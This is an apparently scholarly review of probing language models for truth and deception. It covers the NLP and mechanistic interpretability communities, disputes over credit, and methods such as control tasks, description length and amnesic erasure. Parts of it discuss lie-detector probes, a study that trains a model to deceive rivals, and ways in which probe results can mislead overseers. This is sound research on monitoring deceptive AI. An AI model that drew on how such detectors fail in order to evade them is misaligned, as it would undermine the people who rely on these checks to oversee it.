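The two communities discussed the divide in person in 2023 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop held alongside EMNLP. The organisers invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to join a panel on the subject. Belinkov, one of the workshop's founders, had also written a post inviting them to submit papers to BlackboxNLP and to ACL's interpretability tracks. He argued that meeting at the same conferences would help the community grow even where its members disagreed.

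Mechanistic interpretability researchers had by then begun to send more work to general machine learning conferences. In a 2023 post, Nanda described how much effort it took to rewrite a project for academic readers, and hoped the result would make more of them aware of the field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded in the panel discussion that this outreach had not extended to specialised NLP venues. One deterrent had been ACL's preprint policy, which ACL has since changed.

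A paper submitted to an interpretability track at an NLP conference is more likely to get reviewers who know the probing literature than one submitted to a general machine learning conference. But publishing at an NLP conference doesn't guarantee that a paper cites that literature, as the EMNLP papers by Azaria and Mitchell and by Laurito and colleagues show.

### The forum debate about reinvention

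The most specific public complaint about Burns and colleagues' references came from a safety researcher who had co-written *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey of interpretability methods. In a long Alignment Forum post in early 2023 criticizing the safety community's habits, the researcher called the CCS approach promising but made several objections to how Burns and colleagues had presented it.

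- The related-work section does not engage with the literature on probes.
- Other researchers had already trained probes without supervision. The post cited a 2021 paper by Hoyt and colleagues.
- "Contrastive probing" would have been a clearer name than "contrast-consistent search".
- "Self-supervised" describes the method better than "unsupervised", because it needs pairs of true and false statements.

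The objection to the name matters in practice, because a newcomer who reads about "contrastive probing" knows which older literature to look up. The last objection is mostly about terminology, since the researcher doesn't have to know which statement in a pair is true.

The post described CCS as part of a wider pattern. Its author had often heard safety researchers advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of reading much of the literature, and somewhat dismissively call everyone else's work "traditional interpretability". *Toward Transparent AI* has 21 subsections on different kinds of research. Only four draw significantly on work from the safety community, and only one covers circuits, the small sub-networks that most interested that community.

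The post's longest example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Olah and colleagues called these neurons "polysemantic" and attributed them to "superposition", in which a network spreads a feature across many neurons. Other machine learning researchers had studied a closely related problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and a 2016 paper had described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their vectors as in "superposition". The critic acknowledged that a 2022 paper from the same line of research as the 2020 work discussed the earlier work much more thoroughly, but thought the new terms had helped to isolate two groups that were now studying the same problems under different names.

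Several readers agreed. One had seen the same thing in safety research on learning human values, and said that causal scrubbing, the safety community's method for testing explanations of a network, looked similar to earlier work by Geiger, Thomas Icard and Potts. Others objected. One thought "reinventing" and "renaming" were far too strong for some of the examples, since two problems can be similar without one being a copy of the other. Another strongly downvoted the post because reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable, and felt the post had caricatured the case for doing so. The critic asked for the best version of that case but got no reply in the discussion.

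A side discussion about theories of causality showed how easily such claims are misunderstood. One reader had cited an academic survey as a precedent for a theory popular on the forum, but a second reader couldn't find the theory in it. The first explained that the two approaches differed but addressed the same question, and that people who don't know the existing answers are unlikely to improve on them. The distinction between a shared question and a shared approach also matters for CCS, because Burns and colleagues had precedents for their question even if their loss function was new.

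The work on truth probes gives some support to both sides of the debate. Roger's search for further truth directions resembled nullspace projection but still produced a useful result about CCS. By contrast, Azaria and Mitchell's shuffled-label test was weaker than the control task it resembled.

The complaint came up again in a later forum discussion, where a reader objected that an account of interpretability's history had left out nearly everyone outside the safety community and its associates. The reader was not surprised by the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders and similar methods, and asked why the community mostly ignored outside research that had discussed the same weaknesses.

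### Joint work

Some of the people involved were already working together. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) had four authors, including Andreas, who had mocked the reinvention of probing, and Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had co-written *Toward Transparent AI*. The paper studied why a language model's answers sometimes disagree with a probe trained on its activations. For example, when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, a model gave "yes" a high probability, while a linear probe correctly favoured "no". In some cases the model and the probe were each better on different questions, so combining them improved accuracy. The paper appeared in the main proceedings of EMNLP in December 2023, the month of the BlackboxNLP panel.

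Samuel Marks and Belinkov co-wrote two papers in 2024. *Sparse Feature Circuits* looks for the features inside a language model that cause a particular behaviour and edits them. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, led by Aaron Mueller, surveys the history and theory of causal interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the survey for the argument that researchers should intervene on the features that sparse autoencoders find, to check that the model uses them. They point out that Giulianelli and colleagues in 2018 and the amnesic probing paper had applied the same standard to probes.

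Meetings also became more mixed. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that long-standing NLP researchers often speak at mechanistic interpretability events. They list Max Tegmark and the NLP researcher Mor Geva among the organizers of a 2024 workshop at ICML, and Tegmark and Kenneth Li, the first author of *Inference-Time Intervention*, among the organizers of a regional series in New England. The communities still differ in what they study. For instance, NLP researchers use linguistics and the theory of formal languages more, although mechanistic interpretability researchers are increasingly interested in both.

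## Whether the omitted methods would have changed the findings

Most public complaints were about credit, which leaves open whether the missing methods would have changed any result. The answer depends on the method. Control tasks would probably have confirmed most of the truth-probing results of 2023, because several papers had already dealt with memorisation in another way. Description-length probing could have settled a few comparisons. Amnesic tests matter most, because they provide evidence on whether a model uses the truth direction that a probe finds, and few researchers have run one in full.

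### Random labels need something that recurs

Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could memorise tags in training and reuse them on the test data. They noted that the highest control score a probe can reach is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance on the rest. Azaria and Mitchell's shuffled labels each belonged to a single statement, which makes that share zero, so any probe will score close to chance however good it is at memorising.

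*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shows this effect. Its probes sort a model's evidence for an answer into three classes, and they were right 69% to 91% of the time with real labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels, average accuracy fell to 33.2%, about the same as guessing. This check shows that the probes need meaningful labels to do well, but it can't show how much they memorise.

Readers can easily learn this weaker version from second-hand descriptions. Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", without saying that each word keeps the same label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, cites Hewitt and Liang for its control but gives each question its own random answer. So a paper can cite control tasks and still run a check that would not detect memorisation.

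### A control task for statements about cities

In the city statements that Marks and Tegmark used, the names of cities and countries can recur. Suppose that each city has one true and one false statement, and that each statement has two wordings, one for training and one for testing. A researcher could then toss a coin for each city, or for each combination of city and country:

| Statement | Data | Real label | Random label by city | Random label by city and country |
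|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Chicago is in the United States. | Training | True | True | False |
| The United States is home to Chicago. | Test | True | True | False |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | Training | False | True | False |
| Canada is home to Chicago. | Test | False | True | False |
| The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam. | Training | True | False | True |
| Vietnam is home to Hanoi. | Test | True | False | True |

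If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 92% on random labels assigned by city, its selectivity is 3 points. Selectivity that low would make a part-of-speech result doubtful, but it is not a problem here because each city has one true and one false statement. A probe that only recognised cities would score 50% on the real labels, so the other 45 points must come from something other than city identity.

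The labels by city and country are the better control. If the probe scored 92% on those, it might have reached 95% on the real labels by memorising facts, such as that Chicago is not in Canada, without detecting anything the model knows. If it scored 55%, its selectivity would be 40 points, and memorised facts could explain little of the result.

Measuring selectivity matters only when the same facts appear in both training and testing. Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on a topic left out of its training data, and Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish words. A control probe can only perform at chance on such tests, so selectivity equals accuracy minus 50 points and adds no information.

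A control would have been more useful in *Inference-Time Intervention*, where Li and colleagues split the data at random, so answers to the same question could appear in both sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a suitable version. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states early in the chain. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can do well only by learning each position's success rate.

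A control task for TruthfulQA would shuffle the "true" and "false" labels among the answers to each question. The control score would then measure how accurately a probe can label answers using only the question's identity and the share of its answers that are true. That information doesn't identify which answers are true, so it probably doesn't account for most of Li and colleagues' 83.3% accuracy.

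No published truth probe seems to have been tested with a control task that assigns random labels to recurring names or facts. Some researchers instead design their data so that memorisation doesn't help the probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds pairs of statements from 37 relations, such as where a person was buried. Each subject appears once with a true object and once with a false one, so recognising the subject doesn't help the probe predict the label. The false object is the true object of another subject.

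### Whether linear probes are selective already

Linear probes were the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's tests, and among the main truth papers of 2023, only Azaria and Mitchell's used a multilayer probe. This is a reasonable defence of the truth papers, but it depends on how much there is to memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, the probe had to learn random tags for tens of thousands of distinct words from ELMo vectors of 1,024 numbers. LLaMA-13B's vectors have 5,120 numbers, and a data set may name only several hundred cities. With so many more dimensions than cities, a linear probe could memorise a label for every city.

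A property can also be present in the activations when selectivity is low. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measured selectivity throughout the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative at every stage for two properties of sentence structure, the length and depth of grammatical links. The random labels depended only on which word was present, which is easy to read from the activations, while the real labels depended more on context. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models learned. A truth probe could show the same pattern, since the name of a city is probably easier to read from the activations than whether a claim about it is true.

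Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks on the grounds that memorising words is part of knowing a language. That objection is weaker when researchers are probing for truth. They want to find out whether the model knows, for example, that Chicago isn't in Canada, and a probe that has learned the fact itself can't show this. If Zhu and Rudzicz are right that control tasks are nearly equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' control functions, choosing one over the other would have made little difference to the findings.

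Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raised a more serious problem. They compared ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. It trains a short prefix of vectors that makes GPT-2 itself output the part of speech. They ran every method on the trained model and on a copy with random weights, with these accuracies in percent:

| Method | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
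|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of any method on the trained model, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, but it does best on the random-weights test because it learns almost nothing from an untrained model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan concluded that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. If so, a truth probe could look less selective on a larger model that represents cities more clearly, even though the model's representation of truth is no worse. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on one model than for comparing models or layers.

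Selectivity is also less precise than accuracy, since it is the difference between two estimates. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the usual bound on the error doubles when a study uses a control task. This is a real drawback for truth data sets, some of which have only about a thousand statements.

### Description length when labels are scarce

Description length favours probes that need few labels, which matters for truth because people find many of the interesting questions hard to label. Take 1,000 labeled statements, half of them true. Without a probe, sending the labels costs 1,000 bits. Suppose two probes both reach 90% accuracy with suitable confidence, so that each label then costs about 0.469 bits. One needs 50 examples to get there and the other 500, and until then each label costs a full bit:

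first probe: 50 + 950 × 0.469 ≈ 496 bits

second probe: 500 + 500 × 0.469 ≈ 735 bits

Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but the first learned the pattern much more easily. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), which applied this measure to gender, divides the total by what it would be without a probe. The two probes score 0.50 and 0.73 on that scale, where lower is better.

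Description length would have helped in the argument over whether the reading method in *Representation Engineering* saves data. Computing it for that method and for an ordinary probe, on the same statements, would have measured how much easier the method made it to extract truth. Neither Zou and colleagues nor Ryan Greenblatt had a figure for this.

Unlike accuracy, the measure also penalises a probe for being confidently wrong. In *Cosine Misleads*, probes for the answer letter had a selectivity above 25 points on all five versions of the model. But on several versions, their average loss on held-out questions was higher than that of a guess based on each letter's frequency. Measured in bits, those probes gave no evidence of information about the letter. A developer setting an alarm threshold for a lie detector needs to know about such confident errors.

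Nobody seems to have applied description length to a truth or deception probe. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models know but don't state, comes closest. Its probe did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000. The researchers made this comparison to check that they had trained the probe enough, and it shows that they had. But it covers only the end of the learning curve, whereas description length depends heavily on the first few dozen examples.

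Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Charles Lovering and colleagues in which a model's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easiest to extract, as measured by description length. Description length might therefore have provided some evidence of which truth directions a model uses, though such a correlation can't replace an intervention.

### Erasing truth instead of adding it

The interventions of 2023 mostly added a truth direction to the activations, which can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. Suppose a model answers TRUE whenever *a* + *b* is above 0, where *a* depends on whether the statement is true and *b* is always 0 in ordinary text. Adding 5 to *b* makes the model answer TRUE to almost anything. Erasing *b* doesn't change its answers to ordinary text, but erasing *a* leaves it unable to tell true statements from false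 ones.

According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), a complete amnesic test would also compare erasing truth information with a random erasure of the same size, then explicitly restore the truth information to see whether the model recovers.

Several studies of truth and deception have used the erasing tools for another purpose. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments, then used nullspace projection to remove directions one at a time. They found about 20 directions in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger ones. They offered this as a check that the probes detect deception and not something correlated with it, but a correlated feature could also be readable along many directions. They didn't test whether removing the directions changed the models' arguments.

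*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used a method that learns which direction to erase. In five models, a probe for correct answers had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94 before the erasure and about 0.5 afterwards. With 32 rounds of nullspace projection instead, the AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. The paper concludes that the erased directions are necessary for detecting correctness. These probe results leave open whether the model needs those directions to answer.

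In 2023 Campbell and colleagues erased truth information from Llama 2 and measured its answers, but they did not check whether a random erasure had a similar effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly and removed Bürger and colleagues' truth direction, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The model changed its TRUE or FALSE answer for 18.1% of the statements, compared with 0.7% when they instead removed 16 random sparse autoencoder features.

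This is some of the best evidence so far that a model uses a truth direction, but the comparison with random features is weak. Most of an autoencoder's features are inactive on any given text, so removing 16 at random disturbs the model very little. A harder test would have used a random direction that altered the activations as much as the removal being tested.

The changes also went mostly in one direction. In a closer analysis of 800 statements, Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answers. The model switched from TRUE to FALSE 86 times and from FALSE to TRUE only 4 times, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. If about half the statements were true, losing only the information about truth should have moved accuracy towards 50%. The model had answered TRUE to 710 of the 800 statements before the removal, so the features may encode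 a general bias towards answering TRUE as well as whether a statement is true. Tiwari and colleagues describe the effect as control over the output, not a return to honesty.

The 18.1% could also be too low, because they removed only one of the two directions that Bürger and colleagues found. In the earlier example, plain true and false statements differ by (0, 2). Removing the component along the truth direction (1, 1) leaves (−1, 1), so plain true and false statements can still be told apart.

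Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found the same problem in small networks that track nested brackets or whether a count is odd or even. After Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested (in one, 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after). This can happen if a network stores a property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). If the network also uses the first copy, its answers collapse even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its answers don't change even though it needs the information. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show whether the network needed the property.

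Jiang then used nullspace projection to remove directions until linear probes failed. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Representations that had looked unimportant accounted for most of the models' performance. These tasks have little to do with truth, but the objection still applies to the removal test in *Representation Engineering*, which deleted one direction at a time. It applies less to a direction between two averages, because the theorem behind *LEACE* shows that once that direction is deleted, a new linear probe can find nothing in the same data.

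*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a much larger effect on a narrower question. The researchers took 116 prompts that the model Minerva-7B answered truthfully and removed the direction for the correct answer's own token. The true answer disappeared in 99 cases, compared with 3 when they removed a random direction of equal size. The model still produced the right sentence except for the name. They present this as a check on their method, since removing a word's direction should remove the word, and it is not evidence of a general truth direction.

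No study seems to have combined complete erasure of truth information from a model's representations with a well-matched random control and a measure of the model's answers. Of the omitted methods, this combination had the best chance of changing a finding. If a model judged statements just as well after the erasure, the truth direction would be a by-product that researchers can detect but the model does not use.

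### Confounded data

A probe can pass all of these tests and still read the wrong feature. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives an unusually clear example. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations could therefore be tracking either one. With rivals the two are opposites, so for any such probe

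AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

At the last layer, the probe's AUROC in conversations with rivals was 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. Although that probe had about twice as many training examples and may only have read a copy of the value in the prompt, its score shows that the activations still contained the information. Somebody who saw only the 0.006 might miss this and conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

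A control task wouldn't have exposed the mistake. The first probe had learned a real pattern, so it could have had high selectivity and a short description length. Similarly, the planted words and opinions that misled contrast-consistent search were real patterns in the data.

The probing literature did include a warning about this, though not in the work on control tasks. Belinkov's review has a section on data sets as imperfect stand-ins for the tasks they represent, and says that researchers had hardly studied how the choice of probing data affects results. But it gave readers in 2022 little advice on what to do. By 2024, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* made the same criticism of truth probes directly. It lists Azaria and Mitchell, Li and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark among those who had trained probes on one or a few data sets, where a probe may pick up features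 peculiar to the data.

Later researchers have tried to fix this by designing the data differently. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) adds the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trains the probe to predict whether the added word is right. An answer's length can correlate with its correctness, but the length is the same whichever word follows, so it no longer helps the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes on a new data set of personas who contradict the facts. All eight probes are linear, so the researchers treat the test mainly as a comparison of their training data.
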